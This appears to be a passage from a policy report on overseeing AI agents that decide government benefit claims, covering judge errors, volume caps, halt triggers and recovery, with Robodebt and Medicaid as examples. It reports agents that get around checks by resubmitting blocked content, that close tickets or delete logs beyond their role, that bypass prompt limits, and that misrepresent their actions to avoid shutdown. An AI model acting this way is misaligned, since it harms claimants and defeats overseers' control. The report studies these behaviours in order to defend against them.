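Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For these three judges ρ was 0.56, so they were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, hardly better than a single judge. Ten weaker judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

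Buying the judge from a different vendor may not help much. Tan and colleagues found low overlap, but between much weaker models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between more accurate models, and between models from the same developer. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across vendors as within one.

Judges also seem to share mistakes when they use a scoring sheet. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a model that picks from fixed answers and writes no text. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same vendors also repeated the errors.

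Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human scores. On criteria with several grades, such as the quality of an essay, individual raters matched the average of their colleagues only 51 to 73 percent of the time. The judges may have agreed on a sensible reading that the raters didn't share. Either way, agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. Yu and colleagues replaced their judge with GPT-6 Astra and got the same overall verdict on 92 percent of runs, which they rightly describe as a measure of consistency rather than accuracy.

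Checking an agent's output is especially difficult when the checker is also a language model, because it may well miss the mistakes the agent is prone to make. If both misread an exemption in the same way, the agent will wrongly refuse a claimant and the checker will approve the refusal.

### Checking each action in a radiology test

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested how much automatic checkers can catch before an agent's mistakes reach the record. Six agents used invented patient files to prepare documents such as a summary of who had been told about a finding. Many files included a plausible but misleading statement, like a letter from another hospital that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Each agent worked with basic permissions only, then with 11 added rules, and then with the rules plus a model that checked every entry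 before it went into the record.

| Safeguards | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a model checker | 13.2% |

Together, the safeguards reduced serious errors by about a third. The rules' contribution could be due to chance, but the model checker's probably isn't. With both in place, 17.4 percent of the runs with misleading information still ended in a serious error.

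The agents had usually read the misleading document, and 58 percent of their false statements cited it. The rules could confirm that a source existed and belonged to the right patient, but not that its contents were true. In casework, an agent could make a similar mistake by trusting an employer's letter with the wrong end date.

Only 32 percent of the blocks were justified when both safeguards were on. This did little harm in the test because agents could revise and try again, but an agency employee who had to review every block would spend most of that time on false alarms. A serious error remained in 24 percent of the runs with at least one justified block, sometimes because the agent deleted the blocked claim and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

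Using a larger model as the checker did not reduce errors further, though the researchers tried this with only two of the agents. They suspect the remaining errors looked well supported, so the larger model accepted them too.

### Human reviewers and their limits

People are the usual standard for testing a model judge, but they have weaknesses too, including overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output without really checking it. The Colorado trial found little sign of this. Adjudicators used the model's draft unedited 22 percent of the time and discarded it almost entirely only 1 percent of the time. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the model's originals, so the editing was useful.

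But those adjudicators had no backlog, and Magesh and colleagues warn that habits may change with longer use. The share of unedited drafts is also an ambiguous measure of overreliance, because a good draft needs no editing. An agency could test for overreliance more directly by occasionally inserting a draft with a known fault and recording how often staff catch it. The agency would need to remove each faulty draft before it reached a claimant.

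Reviewers also disagree with one another. Rystrøm and colleagues labelled a sample of research papers using definitions they had written themselves. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 on whether a test was realistic, 0.63 on whether it followed a process and 0.48 on whether it measured fairness. Their model's agreement with them on process was only 0.29, which is a reason for caution if an agency wants a model to judge procedure. Judging claims is a different task from labelling papers, but Colorado's adjudicators also differed so much that the researchers studying them had each one work both with and without the tool.

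Differences between reviewers can look like a change in the agent. If one reviewer fails 10 percent of cases and a stricter one fails 20 percent of similar cases, the agent's error rate appears to double when the stricter reviewer takes over. An agency can guard against this by having two people score some of the same cases, which also shows whether its definition of an error is clear enough.

Lack of resources may be the hardest limit on human review. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the USDA, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted agents to do the work and report back. He would let them run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had sound risk management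 and well-protected networks that it monitored continuously.

Rojas was speaking about AI tools in general rather than benefit decisions, and his conditions mostly address security. Network monitoring can show that an agent opened a file it shouldn't have, but not that it denied benefits to someone who qualified.

Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended human involvement at the same event. He compared using AI to handing a child a gun, in that the adult remains responsible for what happens. This is a good argument for accountability, but it doesn't show that a hurried reviewer will notice a mistake.

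Eminovic and colleagues accept that incorrect AI output can mislead reviewers, but argue that human review is still necessary and should focus on statements that automatic safeguards can't verify. They suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source and having a person confirm before the agent closes a task. Najera and colleagues would similarly have people review the cases where models disagree.

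Much of the disagreement depends on whether human review means checking every decision or only some. At ten minutes each, checking 100,000 decisions a year takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time staff, while checking a random sample of 1,000 takes about 167 hours. Rojas may be right that agencies can no longer check everything, but that is a much weaker argument against checking a sample. Targeted review can make those hours more productive, but it can miss shared errors, because when models make the same mistake, their outputs match and nothing flags the case.

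## Volume caps and limits on what an agent may do

An audit can show that an agent is making mistakes, but people go on receiving wrong decisions until someone notices and acts. A volume cap limits how many people that affects. It works on the first term of this formula:

people wrongly treated = decisions per week × weeks until discovery × error rate

The formula doesn't depend on why the decisions are wrong, so a cap suits an agent as well as it suits a rule engine. But the formula assumes that the agency stops the errors once it discovers them and that the cap doesn't delay the discovery, and either assumption can be false.

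### Robodebt: from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 letters a week

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was a rule engine that demanded repayment from people who seemed to have under-reported their wages while on benefits. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry's description of "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions.

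The Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax records for years. Glenn (2017), writing as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* that this found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so riskiest because the work was expensive. An officer would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, get payroll records from the employer.

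Robodebt removed the officer's role. The system wrote to people asking them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't, it took the income their employer had reported, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly over the fortnights, much as Michigan's program spread a quarter's pay over the weeks. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the method was inaccurate and broke the law's rules for calculating income. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper from the Ombudsman's office by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, calls the decision to stop collecting payroll records "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system".

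According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department sent 20,000 letters a week from September 2016, whereas staff had once reviewed 20,000 cases a year. By January 27, 2017, it had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. At the old pace of about 385 cases a week, the same software could have reached only about 8,000 people in that time.

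The old limit came from the cost of staff. Nobody had designed it as a safeguard, and it disappeared when the department automated the work. An agency that gives a caseworker's tasks to an agent loses the same limit and has to replace it deliberately. Managers may not want to, because the savings depend on volume. The Australian government expected its package of welfare checks to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and could hardly have saved that much at the old pace.

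Discovering the errors did not end the scheme either. By January 2017 the press was running many stories about wrong debts. The department paused the system that month but resumed it after Glenn's report in April, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Glenn had examined the system's rules and judged its debts accurate on the information the department had. An auditor in Michigan might likewise have approved findings that followed the logic tree. The Commission later found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during Glenn's investigation.

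The department kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. The government then repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. When managers deny a fault for nearly three years, a cap may be the only control still limiting the harm, provided those managers can't raise it on their own.

### When a cap only slows the harm

Some agencies audit a fixed share of their decisions. The Home Office, for example, aims to check 2 percent of asylum decisions. When the share is fixed, a cap on decisions also reduces the number of audits, so faults take longer to find.

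If a fault affects one decision in 2,000, auditors have to check about 5,990 decisions for a 95 percent chance of including an example. If they check 1 percent of decisions, they reach that number after the agent has made 599,000, whether that takes 30 weeks or more than 11 years. About 300 people receive a wrong decision either way. A volume cap spreads these errors over a longer period, so the first people affected may wait years for a correction.

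If auditors check a fixed 150 decisions a week, they reach 5,990 in 40 weeks however many the agent makes, and the volume cap makes a large difference.

| Decisions per week | Audits per week | Weeks to check 5,990 | Decisions made by then | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 599 | 599,000 | 300 |
| 20,000 | 200 (1%) | 30 | 599,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 40 | 40,000 | 20 |
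| 20,000 | 150 | 40 | 800,000 | 400 |

The last column follows a simple rule. For a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that affects a small share p of decisions, auditors need to check about 3/p of them. If they check a share a of all decisions, the agent will have made 3/(p × a) decisions by then, and a share p of those will have the fault:

people affected ≈ p × 3/(p × a) = 3/a

A fault's rarity does not change how many people it is likely to harm before auditors find it, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but also harms people more slowly. Auditors who check 1 percent of decisions can expect each fault to reach up to about 300 people before they find it. If they check 15 percent, the number falls to about 20. As far as audits are concerned, a cap therefore reduces the total harm only if it raises the share of decisions that auditors check.

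The rule applies to each fault separately, which is a problem for agents. If auditors check 1 percent of decisions, an agent with 40 unrelated faults of this size could wrongly treat about 12,000 people before the auditors have checked enough decisions.

An agency can also use the rule to choose its cap. To ensure that each fault affects fewer than 50 people, auditors need to check 6 percent of decisions. If they can check 150 a week, which takes 25 hours at ten minutes each, the cap should be 2,500 decisions a week. This assumes that auditors recognise an error when they see one, which Glenn did not do even with the rules in front of him.

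The timing of complaints doesn't depend on audits. If a wrongly billed person complains within a few weeks, a cap reduces the number of people billed in the meantime, even when auditors check a fixed share of cases. But a cap also reduces the number of complaints, and five are easier to dismiss than a hundred.

A sensible cap also depends on how many of those complaints staff can properly hear. Meers and colleagues recommend a gradual rollout where demand for help might overwhelm the phone lines. Robodebt's designers left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online, but the online service worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of a Senate inquiry, reports that debts often shrank once people reached a specialist or obtained a review,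 in one pensioner's case from $7,000 to nothing.

### What to count when an agent does the work

A cap on a rule engine can usually count decisions, because each case goes through the program once and produces one result. An agent may take dozens of steps on a case, so it could stay within a cap of 1,000 cases and still send one claimant 50 letters or alter another person's records.

The agency therefore needs to cap actions as well as cases. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that an agent's small mistake can quickly escalate into mass emails or bulk updates. It recommends rate limits, which cap how often an agent can act. In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies describe a similar scenario, in which a small flaw causes several agents to keep replanning and handing one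 another vague subtasks until they strain the whole system.

A count of actions can still understate how much an agent changes, since one bulk update might change 10,000 records. For actions like that, the cap should apply to the number of records changed or the amount of money demanded.

A cap should also cover all copies of an agent together. If an agency runs 20 copies and caps each at 1,000 decisions a week, it has allowed 20,000 a week. Some agents can also create sub-agents to do part of a task, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators can't always see this happening. It recommends keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly checking it against the agents actually running, and denying access to any that aren't listed. Under Canada's guide, departments should give each agent its own ID, which would let them trace each action to a particular agent and add up what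 all the copies have done.

Whenever the model or the prompt changes, earlier audits no longer describe the agent. An agency that had worked up to 10,000 decisions a week should then return to a low cap until it has new audit results. The Government of Canada tells departments to reassess their controls when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, and agencies should do the same for a new model or prompt.

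Frequent changes make rare faults harder to find because the agency audits fewer decisions from each version. An agency that audits 150 decisions a week and rewrites its prompt every four weeks will check only 600 decisions from each version, which gives it a 26 percent chance of finding a fault that affects one decision in 2,000. The vendor may also change the model without notice, so the agency should return to the low cap if its reference cases suddenly produce different results.

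### Why the limit must sit outside the model

Writing a cap into an agent's prompt, such as "decide no more than 1,000 claims a week", is the easiest method, but the cap may not hold. The agent might well follow it, but a copy that can see only its own work has no count of the claims other copies have decided. The model also has to interpret the instruction, and an applicant's letter could contain wording that it misreads as permission to continue. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives.

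A separate program between the agent and the case system is much more reliable. The agent has no password for the case system, so it must send the program a request to record each decision. The program checks which agent sent the request, adds up the decisions that all copies of the agent have made that week, and either forwards the request or refuses it. Because the program is itself a small rule engine, it refuses the 1,001st request however persuasively the agent words it.

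The program should take its count from the case system's records, because an agent's report of its own work may be wrong. The six agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs, keeping those logs where agents can't alter them, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions.

These limits fail if the agent can act in ways they don't cover. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its files so it can install security updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs because its permissions allow it. A cap on updates would not have counted the deletion.

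The agency also has to decide what happens to the 1,001st claim. If the claim waits until the following week, a cap meant to protect claimants leaves one of them without money. Passing the extra claims to staff avoids this only if the agency has kept enough staff to decide them.

### Reading, drafting and acting

A cap limits how many people an agent can harm, and the agent's permissions limit what it can do to each of them. Canada's guide distinguishes four levels of autonomy and illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings. The right-hand column below applies the same levels to a benefit claim.

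| Level | Arranging a meeting | Handling a benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Suggests times, and a person sends the invitation | Lists missing documents, and a caseworker writes to the claimant |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Drafts an invitation for approval | Drafts the letter for approval |
| 3. High autonomy | Schedules the meeting and notifies the user | Sends the letter and notifies the caseworker |
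| 4. Adaptive autonomy | Watches for changes and reschedules within set limits | Watches wage records and adjusts payments, passing exceptions to staff |

The Government of Canada recommends that agents have read-only access by default where possible, by which it means they can view and draft. A department can add permission to send or update, but only for the step that needs it. A person should confirm any action that changes a record, spends money or sends something out, unless its impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse it. The agent should also display a plain list of what it can and cannot do.

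An agent labelled "draft only" can still trigger actions through its drafts. In one of the guide's case studies, a service agent is meant only to draft replies and route cases. When demand surges, it starts closing clients' tickets because the ticketing software can treat certain replies as resolving the case. In the version the guide recommends, the agent has no permission to change a ticket's status, and it pauses and alerts staff if it tries. The surge still leads to some closures, but staff notice at once and reopen the cases.

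An agency should test what its other software does with an agent's drafts. In a benefits system, saving an unsent letter to the file might start the claimant's time limit for replying.

Reviewers have limited time to approve an agent's decisions. If an agent proposes 20,000 decisions a week to ten full-time reviewers, each decision gets about a minute. Canada's guide asks departments to plan how much oversight they will need, pay for it and allow for reviewers' fatigue. Departments could enforce this by capping the number of proposals each reviewer receives in a day, so that extra proposals wait in a queue instead of shortening every check.

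The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. An agent that misreads an exemption may be as confident in that reading as in any other, so it would not ask for approval.

The same guidance suggests, less convincingly, that several agents approve moderate-risk actions. The leading models shared many mistakes in the test by Hossain and colleagues, so agents built on them could easily approve one another's errors. For high-stakes actions, the guidance adds a human approver.

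Permissions can also depend on the outcome. An agency might let an agent grant claims but have it send every possible refusal to a person, as the VA's rule engine for survivors' claims does. This keeps the agent from wrongly refusing claims, but not from wrongly approving them.

### Expanding in stages

Both sets of guidance advise agencies to start small and give an agent more freedom as they gain experience with it. Robodebt nominally started small. The department ran pilots in 2015, then had staff apply the new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. It put 1,000 cases through the online system from July 2016 before the full launch in September.

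The department had not properly evaluated the pilots or the manual stage, according to the commission's overview in Tasmanian Times. In the pilots, only about 40 percent of people got in touch after receiving a letter. The system averaged the income of anyone who didn't respond, so the department could have predicted that it would average most people's income. Glenn recommended a comprehensive evaluation before any further expansion and an incremental rollout after that.

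Stages protect people only if a bad result in one stage stops the next. An agency could set the condition in advance, for example by allowing the volume to double only if auditors find no more than six errors in 300 random decisions. An agent that got 10 percent of decisions wrong would make about 30 errors in that sample and almost certainly fail. If auditors checked 150 decisions a week, the check would take two weeks. If the agent made 1,000 decisions a week, about 200 people would have received wrong decisions by then, compared with 4,000 at 20,000 a week.

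A check of 300 decisions has only a 14 percent chance of finding a fault that affects one decision in 2,000. If the volume then doubles while auditors still check 150 decisions a week, the share they check halves, and each undiscovered fault can affect twice as many people. The agency therefore has to hire more auditors as the volume grows, or accept more harm from each fault.

The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends reducing an agent's autonomy after failures. This is easier if the agency still has staff who can do the work. Canada's guide suggests having experts occasionally perform the agent's tasks by hand and comparing their results with the agent's, which would also keep the experts in practice.

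### Could benefit casework count as low-risk?

If agents are used only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", as the six agencies advise, they can do little benefit casework. A cap doesn't make refusing claims low-risk, because losing a month's income is just as serious for each victim whether there are 20 or 400.

The word "non-sensitive" excludes even more. Claim files contain medical letters, wage records and details of family life, so an agent handles sensitive information even if it only reads them. The agencies are partly concerned that an attacker could take over an agent and use its access. A cap on decisions would not stop a read-only agent from leaking files.

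Canada's guide is more permissive. It treats administrative decisions that affect people's rights, finances or access to services as high-impact, and says that in many government settings agents work best on narrow internal tasks, with public servants making the final decisions. But its examples of useful work include checking applications for completeness against eligibility rules, summarising files and making recommendations to decision-makers. Canada's own cyber-security centre helped write the stricter guidance, so a Canadian department that wants an agent to summarise claim files could find that the guide supports this while the stricter guidance warns against it.

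The stricter advice seems right for any agent that can change a claim or send a decision. It may be too strict for agents that only read and draft, because slow casework also harms people and an agency can restrict an agent to one file at a time. Some office tasks could meet even the strict standard, such as booking appointments from a calendar that contains no case details. Other tasks look harmless but can affect a claim. For example, if an agent sorting the post puts a doctor's letter under the wrong name, a caseworker may refuse the claim for lack of medical evidence.

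## Halt triggers and correcting decisions already made

A volume cap slows an agent's errors, and a halt trigger stops them if something trips it. Michigan's sharp rise in fraud findings would probably have tripped one, but an agent can make just as many mistakes without changing any figure the agency monitors. Stopping the agent also doesn't help the people it has already treated wrongly, and the agency still has to find them.

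A halt trigger has five parts:

| Part | Example for benefit claims |
|---|---|
| Signal | The share of claims refused each day |
| Threshold | 25.4 percent |
| Who or what stops the system | The program between the agent and the case system |
| Fallback | Staff decide new claims, and existing payments continue |
| Condition for restarting | No more than 12 errors in 1,000 fresh claims |

### An alarm on the refusal rate

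Suppose a system decides 500 claims a day and normally refuses 20 percent of them. The daily rate varies by chance, and its standard error, the usual size of that variation, is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

An alarm set three standard errors above the normal rate goes off at 25.4 percent, or 127 refusals. Chance alone would trigger it on about one working day in 500, or once in two years. Set at two standard errors, it would give a false alarm about every seven weeks, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

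Now suppose a rule engine develops a fault that refuses everyone in a tenth of the caseload. It still refuses 20 percent of the rest, so the overall rate is:

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%

This sets off the alarm on the first day about nine times in ten. By then the system has wrongly refused about 40 of the 50 people in the affected group, and it would have refused the other ten anyway.

A smaller fault takes longer to detect. If the agent refuses everyone in 2 percent of the caseload, the refusal rate rises only to 21.6 percent, which has about a 2 percent chance of triggering the alarm on any given day. A second alarm on the monthly rate would catch this fault about 83 percent of the time, because the standard error falls to 0.4 points over 10,000 decisions and the alarm would sound at 21.2 percent.

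An agent can make many errors without setting off either alarm. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1 percent of all claims and wrongly approves another 1 percent. These errors offset each other, so the refusal rate stays at 20 percent. The agent makes ten wrong decisions a day, or about 2,500 a year, and the alarms sound only by chance.

Breaking the refusal rate down by group can expose some of these errors. Suppose 5 percent of claims have comments in Spanish, and the agent refuses a third of those it should pay. The overall rate rises only to 21.3 percent, but the rate for claims with Spanish comments rises from 20 to about 47 percent. A weekly alarm on that group would almost certainly trip in the first week. But someone would first have to think of grouping claims by language, and an agency that watched 50 groups of this size would get about five false alarms a year.

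All these thresholds assume a steady normal rate, but the rate often changes. A factory closure can bring in a thousand valid claims in a week, and a new law can mean that half the claims approved last month would now be refused. An agency would do better to set its thresholds from how much the rate has varied in the past than from the formula alone.

### Signals for an agent

An agency that relies on an agent needs signals besides the refusal rate, and each has its own blind spot.

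| Signal | How soon it reacts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | The same day, for a large fault | Errors that cancel out, and faults already present when the agency set the normal rate |
| Failed reference cases | Overnight | Kinds of error that the set doesn't include |
| Disagreement between reruns | The same day | Repeatable errors |
| Errors in a random audit | A week or more | Small rises in the error rate |
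| Reversals on appeal | Months | Wrongful approvals, and people who don't appeal |
| Forbidden actions | At once | Harm the agent can do within its permissions |
| Change of model | Before the first affected decision | Unannounced changes, and errors the old model already made |

For a rule engine, one failed reference case is reason enough to stop. A trigger for an agent has to allow some failures. If the agent fails each case one time in 100, it will fail about three cases in a nightly run of 300, so a trigger that allowed no failures would halt it almost daily. A trigger set at nine failures would give a false alarm about once in nine months. If a model change then made the agent fail each of 30 cases one time in three, that trigger would have about a 90% chance of halting it on the first night.

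Reruns can work in a similar way. Suppose an agency reruns 100 of each day's claims and normally gets a different decision on ten. A trigger set at 20 would nearly always catch a jump to 30. It would not flag the seven applicants whom Opus 4.6 refused in all 70 reruns. An agency should also look into a sudden fall in disagreement, because an agent that starts making the same mistake every time will look more consistent.

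The random audit is the only one of these signals that responds to every kind of error, provided the auditors recognise the error, but it isn't very sensitive. In a weekly audit of 150 decisions, an agent with a 2 percent error rate will produce about three errors. If the error rate rose to 10 percent, a trigger set at nine errors would have about a 96 percent chance of tripping in the first week. If the rate doubled to 4 percent, the chance would be about 15 percent each week, so the problem would probably continue for a month or more.

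Appeals are much slower. GAO (2024), the office that audits federal programs for Congress, reports that states must generally resolve Medicaid appeals within 90 days and that a growing number of appeals in Ohio took longer. In 90 days, an agent that decides 500 claims every working day would make about 32,000 more decisions, and at a 2 percent error rate about 640 of them would be wrong. The number of appeals filed is a quicker signal than the number won, and outside complaints can be quicker still. GAO reports that federal officials investigated Texas after outside groups warned them of wrongful Medicaid removals, and found that system errors had cut off about 100,000 eligible people.

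Appeals and complaints would probably not reveal when a system wrongly keeps people on a benefit, because few people appeal against keeping their health cover. In California, a system defect kept about 175,000 people on Medicaid after they should have left. A trigger on the refusal rate should therefore respond to a sudden drop as well as a rise.

A trigger on forbidden actions can stop an agent before it does any harm, for instance when a drafting agent tries to close a case. It doesn't help when the agent is allowed to take the harmful action. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. Refusing a qualified claimant would look just as normal in the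 logs of an agent whose job is to decide claims.

If a vendor gives notice of a new model, the agency can test the model before using it to decide claims. When the vendor changes a model without notice, the agency has to rely on its reference cases.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Software should stop the agent, and a person should decide when to restart it. Michigan's managers welcomed the rise in fraud findings, so a trigger that only emailed them would probably have changed nothing.

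The Government of Canada tells departments to keep the stopping mechanism outside the agent. One reason is that, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns, some agents misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. The safest method is for the program between the agent and the case system to refuse all further requests from every copy of the agent and every sub-agent. Under Canada's guide, each agent should also have a named person accountable for it, a deputy for absences, and a way to pause it if it is unclear who that person is. Otherwise, an agent could keep running after its owner leaves the department because nobody remembered to turn it off.

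Halting a rule engine usually leaves each case either decided or undecided, but an agent may be halted partway through a dozen steps in several systems. It might have stopped a claimant's payment but not yet sent the letter that explains why and how to appeal. The case system would show a finished decision, and the claimant would find out only when the payment didn't arrive.

The Texas errors show how much damage a missing step can do, although the software was an ordinary eligibility system rather than a language-model agent. In some cases it removed people from Medicaid without processing their renewal forms, even though the forms had arrived.

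An agency can prevent most half-finished cases by having the agent prepare all its changes first. The program then records the decision, queues the letter and changes the payment together, or does none of these. If the agency halts the agent before this step, nothing has changed for the claimant, and a caseworker can take over the file. Letters and payments already in a queue need a separate hold, because halting the agent doesn't stop them from being sent.

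Restarting an agent after a halt can also lead it to repeat actions it has no record of, such as sending a letter or, worse, making a payment. If each action has its own reference number, the program can block duplicates.

Some actions cannot be undone, and Canada's guide calls for a legal review of whether an agent should be taking them. For actions that can be undone, its main example includes a one-click stop button and a simple procedure, tested before launch, for reopening the affected cases. The guide suggests measuring how long it takes to pause an agent, how long it takes to fix the problem, and how many cases were affected. An agency could measure the pause time in a drill, which could also reveal a faulty stop button before a real incident.

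### The Medicaid pause of 2023

The largest recent halt in American benefits involved rule-based renewals of Medicaid. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on the condition that they keep people enrolled. States could start removing people again in April 2023. Federal rules required them to first check whether data they already held, such as wage records, showed that a person still qualified, and to ask for a form only if it didn't.

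States had to make this check separately for each person, but many systems made it for the whole household. A child can qualify for Medicaid when a parent doesn't, because the income limits are higher for children. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the program, reported in *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) that the limit for adults in most states was at or below 133 percent of the federal poverty level, while the median limit for children was 255 percent. If a family earned 180 percent of the poverty level, the state's own data would show that the child qualified, but the system would send a form covering everyone. If nobody returned it, the child would lose coverage along with the parent.

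A trigger on the removal rate would have been hard to set because states had removed hardly anyone for three years and had no recent normal rate to compare with. The fault also predated the pandemic in many places. Illinois officials told GAO that they hadn't read the federal guidance as requiring a separate check for each person, so their system was working as they had intended.

In its letter of August 30, 2023, CMS gave states two weeks to report whether they had the problem. Those that did had to stop removing affected people for missing paperwork, restore coverage to those they had wrongly removed, fix their systems and use a stopgap until the fix was ready. States could keep renewing people's coverage, so the halt applied only to the harmful part of the process. The fallback also protected the people affected, because they stayed insured.

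By September 21, 30 states had reported the fault, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). That count includes the District of Columbia (Lieb, *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors*, 2023). All 30 had to pause removals unless they could make sure that eligible people would not lose coverage because of the fault. CMS expected nearly 500,000 people to regain coverage.

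GAO's later figures are somewhat lower and more detailed:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| States with the fault | 29 |
| States in which it cost people their cover | 28 |
| States that CMS required to pause removals over it | 15 |
| People who lost cover | About 420,000 |
| People still waiting for reinstatement in January 2024 | None |

Within five months of the letter, states had restored coverage to everyone they had identified. Michigan was still reviewing its fraud findings in 2017, almost two years after it turned off the automatic decisions.

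States could move this fast because they could search their databases for the people affected, who had been removed for missing paperwork, lived with other enrollees and qualified according to their own data. Where a state couldn't identify these people quickly, CMS told it to reinstate the whole household. That meant covering some parents who no longer qualified, but it was worth it to get the children back on Medicaid without waiting for a better search. States also had to backdate coverage to the day they had ended it and explain how to get unpaid medical bills covered.

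The repairs took much longer. KFF Health News' *Medicaid To Be Reinstated For Nearly 500,000 People Mistakenly Removed* quotes a *Washington Post* report that the federal Medicaid director expected some states to resume all their renewals by the end of September and others to need months. By April 2024 the faulty rule was well known, but GAO found that some states were still checking each household member by hand. Officials told GAO that changing these systems is slow, can require a new contract and can have unintended consequences for enrollees.

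### Who decides claims during a halt

Checking by hand requires staff who know how to do it. GAO interviewed Medicaid officials in six states about the return to normal renewals after only three years of reduced checks. Officials from four of the states had trouble hiring and training enough staff, and some said that many of the staff doing renewals had never handled one before.

An agency that hands casework to an agent could lose its experienced staff in a similar way. The Government of Canada warns that employees who pass decisions to agents may get out of practice and become slower to notice problems.

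A halt also creates a backlog quickly. Suppose the agent decides 500 claims a day and a caseworker needs an hour for each. Replacing the agent would take about 67 caseworkers. If the agency has kept 20, they can decide 150 claims a day, and 7,000 claimants will be waiting after a four-week halt. Managers under that pressure will want to restart the agent whether or not it is fixed.

CMS let states that couldn't manage the manual checks extend affected people's cover for up to 12 months, which needed few staff. This works for benefits that people already receive, because the agency can keep paying while it fixes the problem, but not for new claims, where a halt means someone with no income waits longer for a first payment. For new claims, an agency could make provisional payments to the claimants in most need, at the risk of paying some who don't qualify, or keep enough caseworkers to decide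 the urgent claims.

### When to restart

A rule engine can restart once programmers have corrected and tested the faulty rule. Restarting an agent is harder because a new prompt can create new errors, as it did with Opus 4.6. The agency should therefore test the repaired agent on a fresh random sample of claims before restarting it.

During the halt, while staff decide claims by hand, the agency can test the repaired agent on the same claims without letting its decisions take effect. When the agent and the caseworker disagree, a second caseworker judges which decision is right, since the first caseworker may have made the mistake. Reviewing a random sample of the cases where they agree would help catch errors they share. At 150 claims a day, the agency has 1,000 comparisons in seven working days.

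An agency that wants to be confident that the error rate is below 2 percent can check 149 claims and require no errors, but an agent with a true error rate of 1 percent would fail that test 78 percent of the time. Allowing up to 12 errors in 1,000 claims is fairer. An agent that gets 1 percent of claims wrong then passes about four times in five, while one that gets 2 percent wrong passes about one time in 25.

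A test of this size can still miss rare errors, so the agent should restart under a low cap. Before launch, the agency should also write down the condition for restarting, because a department that chooses its own test after a halt may well choose an easy one. Australia resumed Robodebt after a review that accepted the system's rules.

Sometimes the errors will disappear before anyone repairs anything, as most of Opus 4.6's errors on the spacecraft cases did. An agency that restarted at once would be relying on a change it didn't make and can't explain, and the next change could bring the errors back.

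### Finding the people an agent treated wrongly

Suppose an agent has made 100,000 decisions and an audit suggests that 2,000 are wrong. If the errors share a feature that the agency has recorded, such as a new employer form, a database search can find the affected people, as it did for Medicaid. If nobody knows what the errors have in common, the agency has to screen all 100,000 files, for instance by rerunning each case or using a different model to check it.

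A fairly good screen might catch 80 percent of the errors and wrongly flag 10 percent of the sound decisions. It would send 11,400 files to human reviewers:

2,000 × 0.8 + 98,000 × 0.1 = 1,600 + 9,800

Reviewers would find one wrong decision in every seven files, and the screen would miss 400 people. At ten minutes a file, the review would take 1,900 hours, a little over a year's work for one person. Deciding the claims from scratch could take six times as long.

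The agency can make the screen stricter, but the last victims are expensive to find.

| Method | Files to review | Wrong decisions among them | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen that catches 80% and wrongly flags 10% | 11,400 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Screen that catches 95% and wrongly flags 30% | 31,300 | 1,900 | 100 |
| Review everything | 100,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

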